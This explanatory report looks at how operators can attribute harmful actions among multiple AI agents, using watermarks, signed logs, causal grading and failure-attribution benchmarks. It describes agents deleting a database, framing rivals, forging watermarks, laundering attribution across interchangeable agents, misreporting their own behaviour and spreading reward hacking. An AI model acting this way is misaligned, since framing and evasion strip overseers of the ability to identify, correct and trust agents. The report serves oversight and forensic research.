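Numbered entries can reveal some omissions. If the recorder's entries for tool calls run 500, 501, 503, somebody has removed entry 502 or the recorder failed to write it. The system proposed by Sardianos and colleagues would trigger an alarm as soon as entry 503 arrived. But an action on a channel that nobody monitors leaves no gap in the numbers. A recorder that covered only approved message channels would have missed the message board that OpenAI's agents built.

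As a partial remedy, HANSARD has the operator publish a signed list, before any agent starts work, of the channels it records and those it knows it doesn't. An investigator can then distinguish evidence that has disappeared from evidence the operator never planned to collect. The list can't include channels the operator hasn't thought of.

A gap also shouldn't automatically count against the agent whose record is missing, since a rival may have created the gap. Du and Chen report each party's responsibility as a range. If all of B's own messages pass verification, deleting other messages can widen B's range but can't raise its lower end. A forged message that fails verification has no effect. The company could likewise treat the missing entry 502 as a reason for doubt about all three agents.

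The hardest problem is a recorder that writes false entries from the start. If it records A's deletion under B's name, the hash chain and Merkle tree will preserve the false entry. Requiring B's signature on every request recorded under its name makes this much harder, but the recorder could still leave out A's request or give it the wrong time. The company would be more likely to notice if the firm that hosts the database kept its own log, because an intruder would then have to falsify two logs under different control and make them agree.

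## Can an agent be identified from its output when the logs are missing?

An investigator can often identify an agent from its output if the operator gave each agent its own hidden mark beforehand. Without such marks, writing style and behaviour usually reveal only which model the agent runs on.

### A different signal for each agent

A watermark for AI text is a statistical pattern that readers don't notice but a program with the right key can detect. In a common design, a secret key and the preceding tokens divide the model's vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the software makes the model slightly more likely to choose green ones. The detector counts the green tokens and calculates how far the count exceeds what chance would produce:

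z = (G − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens, G the number of green ones, and γ the share of the vocabulary that is green. Suppose γ is 0.25 and a text of 200 tokens has 90 green ones. Chance would produce about 50, so z is 6.5. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) counts a text as watermarked if z exceeds 4. A text of 20 tokens with nine green ones has the same proportion, but a z of only 2.1. The line that names agent B as the author of the company's script would therefore be far too short to test.

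Watermarks like this normally identify a model. Implicit Execution Tracing (IET), the method in *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao et al., 2026), instead gives each agent its own key. It is meant for texts that combine several agents' work without names or logs. When B writes, the software uses B's key and the last few tokens to shuffle the vocabulary. It then adjusts each token's probability slightly in a pattern that depends on the key, and reverses the shuffle before the model generates the next token.

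Later, an auditor who has every agent's key scores each token against each key. B's tokens tend to score above zero with B's key and average about zero with the others. A single token's score is very weak evidence, so the auditor averages the scores over windows of 64 tokens, starting a new window every 16 tokens. A lasting change in the gap between the two highest-scoring keys suggests that another agent has started writing. The auditor divides the text at these points and assigns each segment to the agent whose key scores highest.

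The tests used groups of four, five and six agents that passed messages along a chain, through a central agent, or down a tree. All the agents ran on the same small Llama 3.1 model. IET assigned 82–87% of tokens to the right agent. Two other language models, given only the text, got 19–32% right, little better than guessing. IET's marks didn't significantly change the agents' scores on two mathematics tests.

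The marks survived ordinary editing fairly well. Redacting names and email addresses made little difference. In another test, in which the auditor already knew where each segment began, cutting a quarter of the text lowered accuracy by less than 1%, and translating it into Chinese and back lowered it by about 5%.

Knowing which agent wrote what isn't enough to determine which one caused a failure. In transcripts of failed group tasks, a language model correctly named the responsible agent 35–54% of the time when it could see the agents' names and 0–4% of the time when it couldn't. IET recovered enough of the identities to raise the latter rate to 22–24%.

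IET also assumes that the agents cooperate and that one of them wrote the text. Adding eight unused keys to a group of four barely affected accuracy, but an outsider's text could still fit one of the keys by chance. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (Fu and Russell, 2025) shows that the more users a watermark has to distinguish, the more likely unmarked text is to look marked. Suppose each key has a one in 1,000 chance of fitting an outsider's text. If an operator independently checks keys for 1,200 agents, roughly the number that used the message board at OpenAI, there is a 70% chance that at least one fits. Fu and Russell propose embedding a second watermark that shows only whether the text is marked at all.

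### Marking actions instead of words

Action logs are harder to mark than prose, and *TRACE* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons. First, a log records the action but loses most of the words the agent produced while choosing it. Second, an agent makes few decisions. Gao and colleagues counted about 1.4 usable decisions per task in ToolBench, a test of using online services, and 23–25 steps per task in ALFWorld, a simulated household. Third, at many steps only one action is sensible, and a mark that pushed the agent towards a different one would harm its work.

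*AgentMark* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) encodes an identifying number in an agent's choice of actions. At each step, the agent lists its possible next actions with a probability for each. The software uses a secret key and part of the number to pick one, while still choosing actions in proportion to their probabilities. Someone who has the key, the probabilities and a record of what the agent saw can recover the number. A choice among four equally likely actions can carry about two bits of the number, while a choice in which one action is nearly certain carries almost none.

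Because AgentMark preserves the probabilities, it barely affected the agent's performance. In ALFWorld's standard tasks, the success rate was 89.3% with the mark and 89.5% without it. A cruder mark that made certain actions more likely lowered the rate to 78.8%. AgentMark carried about 1.2 bits per step in those tasks and 0.49 in ToolBench.

At those rates, an operator needs a fairly long record to identify one agent among many. Giving 1,200 agents different numbers takes 11 bits, because 2^11 is 2,048. The operator also needs spare bits to guard against chance matches. With k spare bits, an unmarked log or the wrong key passes the check about once in 2^k attempts, so eight spare bits keep false matches below 1%. The total would be 19 bits, or roughly four ToolBench tasks or one ALFWorld task. Deleting a database is a single action, so it could never identify B by itself.

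AgentMark also depends on an accurate record of the agent's observations. When Huang and colleagues reworded these observations without changing their meaning, they recovered the right bits in only 17% of steps.

TRACE is designed for a harder case, in which a dishonest reseller can edit the agent's log. It uses two marks. The first, like AgentMark, affects which action the agent picks. Its key depends on the preceding actions, so deleting part of the log damages this mark only near the deletion. The second mark adds a harmless extra record after some decisions, in a pattern that depends on each decision's position. Rewording the log doesn't change the number of records.

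In ToolBench, deleting 70% of the observations reduced the z-score of TRACE's first mark from 11.34 to 4.06, still above the study's threshold of 2. Replacing the recorded actions with plausible alternatives destroyed the first mark but left the second mark's z-score unchanged at 14.34. It also reduced AgentMark's score from 15.85 to −4.04. With rare exceptions, TRACE's two marks failed together only when the attacker deleted 70% of the observations and replaced at least 60% of the actions.

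Each of TRACE's marks identified a single ALFWorld log as the provider's 85–94% of the time, with false alarms limited to 1%. For ToolBench's short tasks, the second mark needed about ten logs combined.

TRACE tests whether a log came from a particular provider's agent. To distinguish A, B and C, the company would have to give each its own keys, which the study didn't try. It would also have to allow for copying, because the first mark depends only on the sequence of actions. If A deliberately repeated a sequence that B had performed, A's log could show B's mark. The second mark also depends on the task's identifier, so it wouldn't carry over to another task.

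### From behaviour to an account

Sometimes the logs exist but belong to someone else. A victim can see what an agent does but not which account it uses. The vendor that hosts the model has that account information, but can't see what the agent does elsewhere. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to link an agent's observed actions to its account, and cites the Hugging Face attack as an example of why this is needed.

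An authorised body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, puts distinctive content where the agent will read it and records when that happens. It then asks vendors to search for the content in their logs from a short period around that time. A vendor that finds it can identify the session and the account.

The content can be as simple as an invented reference code. In the tests, the search found every code that reached the model. But an operator that wants to hide can filter out such codes or reword everything its agent reads. The authority therefore also secretly picks several properties of meaning and style from a list, such as a caller's mood or the purpose of a web page, and works them into the content. The vendor then looks for sessions that show most of them.

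Chocron and colleagues tested this version on synthetic chat conversations, web pages, and an agent solving hacking exercises, with five properties each time:

| Setting | Found with no evasion | Found after general rewording | Found after the operator rewrote every listed property | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
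| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The last column matters most for anyone wrongly accused. If 1,000 unrelated web sessions were active during the search period, about 106 would match. Requiring six of the seven properties would reduce this to about two, but the search would then find only 77% of marked pages. Chocron and colleagues treat the matches as candidates for investigation, not proof.

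The protocol works only while the agent is still active, so it couldn't show who deleted the company's database last night. Even if the culprit came back, finding the company's own account would add nothing. If the company had recorded which agent used which session, it could use the session to distinguish A from B. But A could pass the planted content to B, and B's session would then match too.

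### Marks that point to the wrong source

Gloaguen and colleagues warn that if a watermark encodes a customer's identity, someone could forge it to incriminate that customer.

Forgers don't necessarily need the key, because they can learn a watermark's pattern from samples of marked text. *DITTO* (2025) describes training one model to imitate another's watermark so that a detector attributes its text to the other model. In *RLSpoofer* (2026), a small model fooled one watermark's detector 62% of the time after training on only 100 pairs of texts. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that text from one forging method passed the detector 98–100% of the time, but only 47–64% of the time did it both pass and have reasonable quality. These studies forged models' watermarks rather than marks for individual agents, but an agent that shares a repository with B could easily collect samples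 of B's work.

Altering something B really wrote may be simpler. *DualGuard* (2025) points out that watermarks designed to survive editing can also survive the insertion of harmful content, which is then wrongly attributed to the model. If A changed the database name in B's script from the test database to the production one, the script would still carry B's watermark. IET averages over 64 tokens, so it would almost certainly miss the change.

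Gloaguen and colleagues developed a test for forged watermarks. A forger knows which tokens are green mainly after phrases that were common in its samples, so its text has more green tokens after common phrases than after rare ones, beyond what the genuine watermark would produce. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the test caught more than 90% of forgeries by the two methods they studied when the text was 3,000 tokens long, and between 16% and 62% when it was 500 tokens long. The test doesn't work if the forger has stolen the watermark key, so the company would have to keep watermark keys away from the agents, as it would with log-signing keys.

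DualGuard embeds two watermark signals to try to distinguish harmful text that the model wrote from text that somebody added later. Other designs resist forgery better but give up useful properties, such as surviving edits. *PURA* (2026), which presents a watermark for attributing text, cautions against punishing anyone based on a watermark alone. *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* (2026) likewise advises against using one as the only evidence in a major decision.

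### Telling models apart, but not copies

If the output carries no identifying marks, investigators can look for a model's habits. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that made attacking agents supply information before they could continue. One service asked for a short text with each request. The team picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time, using the model names the agents gave and the way they wrote. It also identified the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, in 92% of runs with four harnesses. One clue was how long an agent waited before giving up on a slow command. Agents told to give a false name still wrote in ways that helped identify their model.

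An agent's actions can be enough to identify the model behind it. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to distinguish 14 models by how they clicked, scrolled and paused on websites. Scores ranged from 45% for the hardest model to identify to 96% for the easiest, where 100% means no mistakes. But when the team trained the classifier on one harness and tested it on another, accuracy fell almost to chance. The classifier was also much less reliable at detecting when a model was absent from its training data.

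All of these results are about telling different models apart. Two copies of one model with the same harness, instructions and context are equally likely to produce any given text, so the Bayes factor is always 1, and a better classifier or a longer text wouldn't help distinguish them.

Differences in what the copies have read and worked on can still help identify which one wrote a text. In the IET tests, a method that used no watermark compared the text with a profile of each agent and attributed 73–77% of tokens to the right agent, even though every agent ran on the same model. Such evidence is much easier to fake than a keyed mark, because agent A can read agent B's work and write about the same things.

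### Could these methods clear or convict B?

For the company with the deleted database, the answer depends on what it set up beforehand:

| Method | What a match identifies | What it could show about B |
|---|---|---|
| IET, with a key for each agent | The agent that wrote the text | Whether B wrote the script, but not whether B ran it |
| AgentMark or TRACE, with a key for each agent | The agent that made a series of decisions | Whether a long log that includes the deletion is B's |
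| Planted content and a vendor search | A session and an account | Whether an agent that is still active is B, if the company kept session records |
| Model fingerprinting | A model and perhaps its harness | Nothing that distinguishes B from A and C |

IET would be most useful if it contradicted the script's first line. If that line named B but the rest of the script carried A's mark, the company would have good reason to think somebody had put B's name on A's work. B could still have run the script, but the first line would no longer be much evidence that it did.

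B's mark in the script would be weaker evidence against B, because another agent might have reused B's code. Suppose the three agents start out equally suspect, a guilty B would write the script itself 95% of the time, and a guilty A or C would reuse B's code 10% of the time. The probability that B did it is 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.1 + 0.1), or 0.83. If A and C would reuse B's code 40% of the time, the probability falls to 0.54. Both figures assume that the detector identifies the mark correctly, which is less certain for a script than for the conversations in the IET tests, because code often leaves a model little choice about the next token and so fewer chances to leave a mark.

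The company can't add any of these marks to a script or log that already exists. If it issued no keys before the deletion, it can still use fingerprinting to look for signs that an outsider running a different model wrote the script. If the script matches the company's own model, all three agents remain suspects.

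## Who is responsible when one agent gets another to act?

If agent A gets agent B to do something harmful, both caused the harm, and whether either is at fault depends on what each was supposed to do. Suppose A puts the false note from the earlier example of induced action, which says a database is obsolete, in the agents' shared memory, and B then deletes the database with its own key. The signed record correctly shows that B deleted it, but even a perfect log doesn't settle who is at fault.

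### The confused deputy

Computer security researchers call a program in B's position a confused deputy. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, which turns source code into a program that can run, kept usage statistics in a protected directory, so the operators had given it permission to write files there. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user chose the system's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

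Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler running "with authority stemming from two sources", the user and the operators. Lecture slides from Aarhus University (2023) show why the obvious fixes fail. Users sometimes have good reasons to send output to another directory, so the compiler can't refuse all such requests. It could refuse to write to the billing file, but other files in that directory may be just as sensitive.

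B is a confused deputy too. The company gave it the power to delete databases, and A chose the database. The compiler took only a file name from the user, but almost any text B reads can act as an instruction, which makes prompt injection possible. Marking text as untrusted helps only partly. Sardianos and colleagues cite evidence that marked text still measurably influences agents.

Hardy's remedy was capabilities, tokens that each identify a resource and grant a right to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, but didn't have one. The security company Semgrep recommends the same approach for AI agents in *Security Like It's 1977* (2026). If B could delete a database only with a token from whoever requested the deletion, a note without a token would have no effect. A deletion would also leave a record of whose token B had used. But this wouldn't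 help if A had the right to delete the database, or if B held a token for routine maintenance and the note misled B about where to use it.

### Three separate findings

An investigator of the deleted database has three questions to answer, each with different evidence:

| Question | Answer | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Who executed the deletion? | B | The signed log |
| Who caused it? | A and B | What would have happened without A's note or B's decision |
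| Who was at fault? | A, if it knew the note was false; B, if it should have checked | The rules for each agent and what each had read |

Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. If A had written the note because it misread a document, the note would still have caused the deletion, but A wouldn't have framed anyone. If A had copied the note from a web page, the investigator would also need to find out who wrote the page.

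Some tools for finding the cause of agents' failures already address cases like B's. In *VerifyMAS* (2026), a language model tests possible explanations for a failure and is told not to blame agents that only followed a faulty agent's instructions, unless their own action also contributed. This rule probably wouldn't excuse B, because its action destroyed the database. The investigator still has to decide whether B was wrong to follow the note.

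### When removing one cause changes nothing

The usual test for a cause is the but-for test, under which an event caused a harm if the harm wouldn't have happened without it. The test works in the simple case where agent A writes a note that leads agent B to delete a database. A's note and B's decision both count as causes, because the database wouldn't have been deleted if either had been missing.

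The test fails when there are two sufficient causes. Suppose agent C had independently left a similar note, and either note alone would have convinced B. If we remove either note, B still deletes the database because of the other, so neither note counts as a cause under the test. Only B's decision does, so B, the agent that was deceived, appears to be the only one involved.

Backup plans cause a similar problem. Suppose A itself deletes the database at 2:00 a.m., and C had planned to delete it at 2:05 if it still existed. The database would have been lost even if A had done nothing, so A fails the but-for test despite having deleted it.

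Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of causation that handles both cases. Under the version Halpern published in 2015, an investigator can remove the suspected cause while holding some other facts fixed as they actually were. The investigator can also remove several events together, as long as no smaller group would have been enough to change the outcome.

In the backup case, C did not delete the database. If the investigator holds that fact fixed and removes A's deletion, the database survives, so A's deletion was a cause. C's plan was not a cause, because removing it changes nothing, no matter what else the investigator holds fixed.

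When there are two notes, holding facts fixed doesn't show that either one alone was a cause, because the other note really did exist. But removing both notes saves the database, while removing only one doesn't, so the two notes together were a cause and each was part of it.

Du and Chen turn this into a grade, adapted from earlier work by Hana Chockler and Halpern:

grade = 1 ÷ (events removed + facts held fixed)

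B's decision gets a grade of 1, because removing it alone saves the database. A's and C's notes get 1/2 each, because the investigator has to remove two events to save it. In the backup case, A's deletion also gets 1/2, because the investigator has to remove one event and hold one fact fixed. B's higher grade means only that a smaller change would have prevented the harm. The grades aren't shares of the blame and don't have to add up to 1.

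### Spreading an act over many agents

An agent that expects an investigation could exploit a weakness of the but-for test by spreading a harmful act over interchangeable agents until removing any one of them would not change the outcome. Sardianos and colleagues call this "attribution laundering".

Under their HANSARD design, investigators would detect this by replaying the incident many times with and without each agent. The effect of an agent, v, is how much the probability of harm falls when investigators remove it. The other agents can react freely in these replays, so one of them may step in. Investigators then compare the effect of removing everyone with the sum of the individual effects:

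ρ = [v(all agents) − sum of v(each agent)] ÷ v(all agents)

A value near 1 means that the combination of agents produced the harm and no individual was decisive. A value of 0 or below suggests that individuals could have prevented it. The measure gives these results for three versions of the deletion, assuming that removing all three agents would always have saved the database:

| What happened | v(A) | v(B) | v(C) | ρ |
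|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three were ready to delete the database, and any one was enough | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A left a note and B acted on it | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| A and C each left a sufficient note and B acted on them | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, ρ is 0 because B was decisive, even though A and C have laundered their part in the deletion. If the investigator calculates ρ for A and C alone, it rises to 1, so one figure for the whole group isn't enough. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied how the measure behaves when some agents are interchangeable and others act in sequence.

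They would also divide the total effect among the agents using the Shapley value, which averages each agent's contribution over every order in which investigators could remove the agents. In the last row, B gets 2/3 and A and C get 1/6 each. The deceived agent gets the largest share because the calculation measures influence, not deceit. Sardianos and colleagues cite a study in which no formal measure of responsibility consistently matched people's judgments. HANSARD therefore provides evidence and measurements but does not decide who is responsible.

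It also limits what investigators may claim from each level of evidence:

| Tier | Evidence | Strongest claim allowed |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A plausible story based on the record | A hypothesis |
| E1 | A sealed record from one witness, with proof that nobody changed or removed entries | What the record contains, and advice on repairs |
| E2 | The same, plus replays with and without the suspected cause | What caused the harm |
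| E3 | The same, confirmed by independent witnesses under separate control | Which person or organisation is accountable |

The tier the company can reach depends on what it set up before the incident. If it kept the only record on its own servers, it could get no further than E2, however long it investigated. Its search for causes would also hold only up to a stated number of facts fixed, so finding no cause would never clear anyone.

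When several interchangeable agents are each able to trigger the same serious action, HANSARD could give a warning before any harm happens. But companies often run interchangeable agents so that one can take over if another fails, and these would set off the warning too. Sardianos and colleagues have described the design but haven't built or tested it.

### Involved but not at fault

Du and Chen built and tested a system called Audita. It first discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome, such as C's planned deletion at 2:05. It then grades the remaining causes, replays the incident without each one, and reports only those whose removal lowers the risk of harm. Finally, it checks whether each agent broke a rule it was supposed to follow. It labels an agent that faithfully passed on someone else's instruction a "conduit".

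These grades also produce the ranges that Audita reports when evidence is missing. Suppose A and C both left notes, and B's signed request to delete the database cites both notes, but somebody has since erased C's note from the record. If C's note counts, A's grade is 1/2. If it doesn't, A's note was enough by itself, and A's grade is 1. Audita would report a range from 1/2 to 1 for A.

Deletions can't raise the lower end for an agent whose own messages all pass verification. The lower end is the smallest grade that fits the surviving evidence, and losing evidence only adds possibilities. Erasing C's note made A's role less certain, but no more can be proved against A than before.

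Du and Chen also tested attacks like the one in which A deletes the database and cites B's backup report as its reason. In all 600 simulated incidents, the innocent agent's involvement rose to the maximum of 1, but Audita never found it at fault, because finding fault requires proof that the agent's own recorded conduct broke a rule. Audita also named the attacker every time. This resembles non-frameability, except that it protects an innocent agent from being found at fault, not from being a cause.

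Whether B is at fault depends on which rules the operator wrote. If the company requires B to get an employee's approval before deleting a production database, B is at fault for trusting the note. If no such rule exists, B is involved but not at fault. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of conduct, the finding of fault changed in 69.8% of cases. They also prove that no standard based only on the record can both clear every agent that followed the rules and catch every wrong output that caused harm, because agents that follow the rules still make honest mistakes.

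Audita's guarantees depend on three assumptions, including that no keys are stolen and that agents influence each other only through the recorded channel. The case at the start of this section may break the assumption about the channel. Du and Chen say their auditor can't see influence through shared parts of the environment, so it would miss A's note unless the company recorded every write to shared memory, as HANSARD proposes. When they moved 31% of the coordination off the channel, Audita missed some of the responsibility but didn't wrongly blame any agent in 1,200 runs.

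The third assumption is exact replay. Without it, the company can only estimate how much A's note raised the risk.

Du and Chen tested Audita on groups of agents solving school mathematics problems, with some faults added on purpose. They measured the total difference between the reported and true responsibility, so lower is better. A language model reading the log scored 0.589, the Shapley value 0.223, and Audita 0.159 without access to the correct answers. In 138 of the 145 failures, two agents were jointly responsible, typically one that made an error and one that should have caught it, so a method that names only one agent would have missed the other.

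The comparison favours Audita because the "true" responsibility came from the same kind of definition that Audita uses. The main tests also used Qwen2.5-72B, which is far behind the best models of 2026, and a stronger judge might have done better.

Another test used 300 simulated accidents that had no culprit. Audita blamed no agent in any of them, but the language-model judges named one every time, even though their prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. An operator should therefore test a model on cases with no culprit before asking it which agent was responsible.

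Audita's exact method doesn't suit large incidents. Each additional candidate cause doubles the computation, and analyzing about eight candidates takes a second. Hundreds of agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, so investigators would have had to shorten the list of candidates by other means first. All of Du and Chen's evidence comes from simulations and test problems, and they haven't tried Audita on a company's working system.

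### Finding the faulty agent from the log alone

Operators often can't replay an incident, so most automated methods have a language model read the log and name the agent and step that caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard test, Who&When, which contains 184 failures from 127 groups of agents. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the failures, and were unsure about 15–30% of their labels.

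Who&When attributes a failure to the agent that made the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This is a but-for test, and it has the same weakness. If only A had left a false note, the test would identify A. If A and C had both left one, correcting either note alone would not have prevented the failure, so the test would identify B.

The best results in 2025 were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step, but accuracy has improved a lot since then. *Scope Delineation Before Localization* (Sun, Li and colleagues) first has a model mark suspicious steps, such as an agent exceeding its role or repeating a command, and then choose among them. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps which steps used the results of earlier ones. In one of its examples, one agent retrieved a correct table of films, a second overlooked a film in it,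 and the final answer was wrong. By following the links, the method correctly attributed the error to the second agent.

Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, also check whether each agent introduced an error, passed on one it received, or corrected it. In their example, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the US presidential birthplaces farthest apart, but the next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy. Adding these checks raised accuracy in identifying the step at fault by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points, compared with using only the connections between steps. The distinction would be useful for the deleted database, where A introduced the false claim and B acted on it.

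| Method | Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best results | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Sun and colleagues, with GPT-4o | Who&When, two parts | 63% and 68% | 28% and 33% |
| Deng and colleagues, with GLM-5.2 | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues, with GLM-5.2 | Part of Who&When Pro | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Guo and colleagues | Average of five sets from both tests | 66.8% | 57.6% |

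The higher scores on Who&When Pro should be read with some caution. *ReCast* (2026) describes how Who&When Pro's makers produced 12,326 failures by adding one error to a successful run and keeping the runs that then failed. This makes the right answer more certain, but an added error can look different from a natural one.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, built a simple classifier that looked at the wording of each step separately, so it couldn't check whether a step contradicted an earlier one. In the two agent systems that recorded their reasoning, it still found the faulty step 95–100% of the time, while GPT-4.1 found it 58.8% of the time in one of those systems. Models trained on that system's labels scored almost 100%, partly by using the fact that the recorded reasoning stopped after the error. When Xu and Gao added more reasoning after the error, the trained models'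 accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points.

Guo and colleagues also found hidden fields in the data that revealed the added error, and removed them before testing. Even so, they named the right step in 80.9% of the Who&When Pro runs of one agent system, Magentic-One, but in only 31.0% of its natural failures in Who&When. Part of this gap may be because the natural logs are long, averaging about 50 steps. The lower figure is probably closer to the accuracy to expect in a real incident.

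The choice of score also matters. In a test called Aegis, several agents can be at fault. Xu and Gao found that blaming every agent scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When credit required naming the exact set of guilty agents, blaming everyone scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%. An operator that looks only at the partial-credit score could choose a method that accuses every innocent agent.

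Some researchers doubt that each failure has only one correct attribution. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares models with several human experts and finds that a model asked repeatedly gives a range of reasonable answers similar to the experts'. If the company's model named A in some attempts and B in others, that could mean both contributed.

It may help to ask only where one aspect of an action came from, as Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues do in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026). When an agent cancels a flight, for example, the decision to cancel may come from the airline's policy and the booking number from the customer. The company could similarly ask what led B to delete a database at all and what led it to choose that one. The second question should lead to A's note. Liu and colleagues' method found the right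 source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best commercial model they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6. They caution that tracing an action to its source doesn't assign responsibility for it.

### When the culprit can write to the judge

The failures in Who&When and Who&When Pro are errors in ordinary tasks where no agent is trying to mislead the investigator. But a culprit that expects a model to read the log can write entries meant to mislead that model.

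*Modal Logic Neural Networks* (2025) describes a small test in which six agents running on the same model negotiated a $50,000 budget over 12 rounds. One of them was a saboteur. When the saboteur openly contradicted itself, a language model reading the transcript identified it in all 15 runs. When the saboteur inserted text that framed an honest agent, the language model identified the saboteur in only five of 15 runs.

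The paper's own method, which checks each agent's statements for contradictions, found the saboteur in all 15 runs. The false accusation was part of the saboteur's statements, so it couldn't lower the honest agent's score. As a similar safeguard, Audita bases a finding of fault on the accused agent's own conduct. But 15 runs is a small sample, and the paper attributes the method's advantage to the component that detects contradictions, which an ordinary judge could also use. The method could also miss a saboteur that told a consistent lie.

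A culprit could instead change the log before the judge reads it. When Du and Chen forged entries in unsigned copies of their logs, they framed an innocent agent in all 450 attempts. The same forgeries had no effect on the signed versions.

Researchers have also begun to test attacks that spread from one agent to another, which are closer to A's note. *CASPIAN* (2026) uses 558 attack scenarios, including attacks through tools and memory, to test whether a monitor can find the agent where an attack began and the path it took. Other defences would be easier to fool. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) points out that methods for detecting and downgrading malicious agents often trust agents' reports of their own behaviour. A could falsely report that it had only read the shared memory, and such a method would count the report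 in A's favour.

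## How does framing undermine oversight, and what can operators do while in doubt?

Framing leaves the guilty agent running while the operator acts against an innocent one, and it makes honest reports and correct findings easier to dismiss. Until the operator knows which agent is responsible, the safest response is usually to save the evidence before anything changes and restrict every suspect in ways the operator can undo.

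### Five harms

The most direct harm is that the culprit keeps its access. Suppose the company with the deleted database stops agent B because B's name is in the script. If A typed the name, A can go on to delete the backups. In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town, the cheating host that upheld 55 false reports also shielded one of its own agents, which committed 71 crimes without being sanctioned. When all three organisations checked a shared record, none of the same false reports succeeded.

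The researchers scripted the host's cheating, so the result doesn't show how often agents would cause such errors on their own. The argument also assumes that the culprit would do further damage. If A deleted the database by mistake, it may have no reason to delete anything else, although whatever misled it could still mislead another agent.

An operator can also shut down an honest agent, and dishonest agents can exploit this. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated agents that marketed products, competed as chatbots or fished in a shared lake. Half the agents in each setting were meant to misbehave. In one version, the researchers had fine-tuned these agents (trained them further) on bad advice and insecure code. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and a single report permanently removed the accused agent.

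The fine-tuned agents filed many false reports against rival marketers and chatbots, although their extra training had nothing to do with reporting. Good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing setting, the same kind of agent reported mostly real offenders, perhaps because a fisher gains from removing whoever is emptying the lake.

An operator could check a report before acting on it. Ye and Steinhardt tried this with a very small model as the checker, and checking helped separate good agents from bad ones in at least 11 of 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent.

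Wrongly stopping a monitor would do more harm than wrongly stopping an ordinary agent, because the operator would also lose the monitor's future warnings. This is an inference, since the simulations had no agent whose only job was to watch the others. But checkers are already easy to blame under the rule used in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for finding the causes of failures. If an agent invents a fact and the checker misses it, the benchmark attributes the failure to the checker, because the task could still have succeeded until the checker missed it. An operator that used this rule to decide which agent to remove would lose the checker and keep the agent that invented the fact.

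A third harm could come from training. Guo and colleagues describe failure attribution as a foundation for debugging and corrective feedback, so a wrong attribution can lead to wrong corrections. Suppose A leaves a false note about the database, B acts on it, and the company blames only B. Training on that finding might teach the model to ignore notes from other agents, including honest warnings. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scored well, so A's framing might become more common because it avoided a penalty.

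If the company penalises the deletion itself, naming the wrong instance hardly matters, because A, B and C run the same model. But if it penalises everything in B's transcript from that night, it may discourage behaviour that was harmless or useful. This harm follows from how training works, but none of these experiments trained a model on a false attribution.

Framing could also make agents' reports less valuable. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), one cheating agent led 61 of 80 others to cheat when nobody warned them. After one warning from an honest agent, 12 cheated, and after two warnings, only two did. If false accusations led agents or people to ignore warnings, most of this benefit would disappear.

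That last step is an inference, and a test contradicted one version of it. Hyland-Wood and colleagues expected honest agents to report fewer crimes once the cheating host kept rejecting their complaints. Instead, the two honest organisations filed three complaints on the first day and 24 on the second. Readers no longer believing reports may be a greater danger than witnesses no longer making them. In an earlier study in the same town, offenders also retaliated against witnesses, committing 32 crimes against agents that had reported them.

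Finally, a guilty agent or its operator can deny a correct finding by claiming that the agent was framed. People accused of computer crimes already make such claims, but for AI agents this is mostly a prediction. Such denials are plausible partly because, as *Who Broke the System?* (2026) notes, people who label the causes of agents' failures often disagree. If the operator vaguely claims that anyone could have typed B's name, the company can best respond with a finding based on evidence other than the name.

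### How good are agents as witnesses?

The company will probably want to ask A and C what they know about B. Their answers are useful only if somebody can tell honest witnesses from dishonest ones, and Anthropic tested whether AI models can do this.

In each episode of the test, an agent called the listener made 10 to 15 decisions about a situation it couldn't observe, such as which of two routes was faster. It relied on four scripted scouts, which each reported on part of the situation. These parts overlapped, so a false report would eventually contradict an honest one. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that affected the decision, and nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable.

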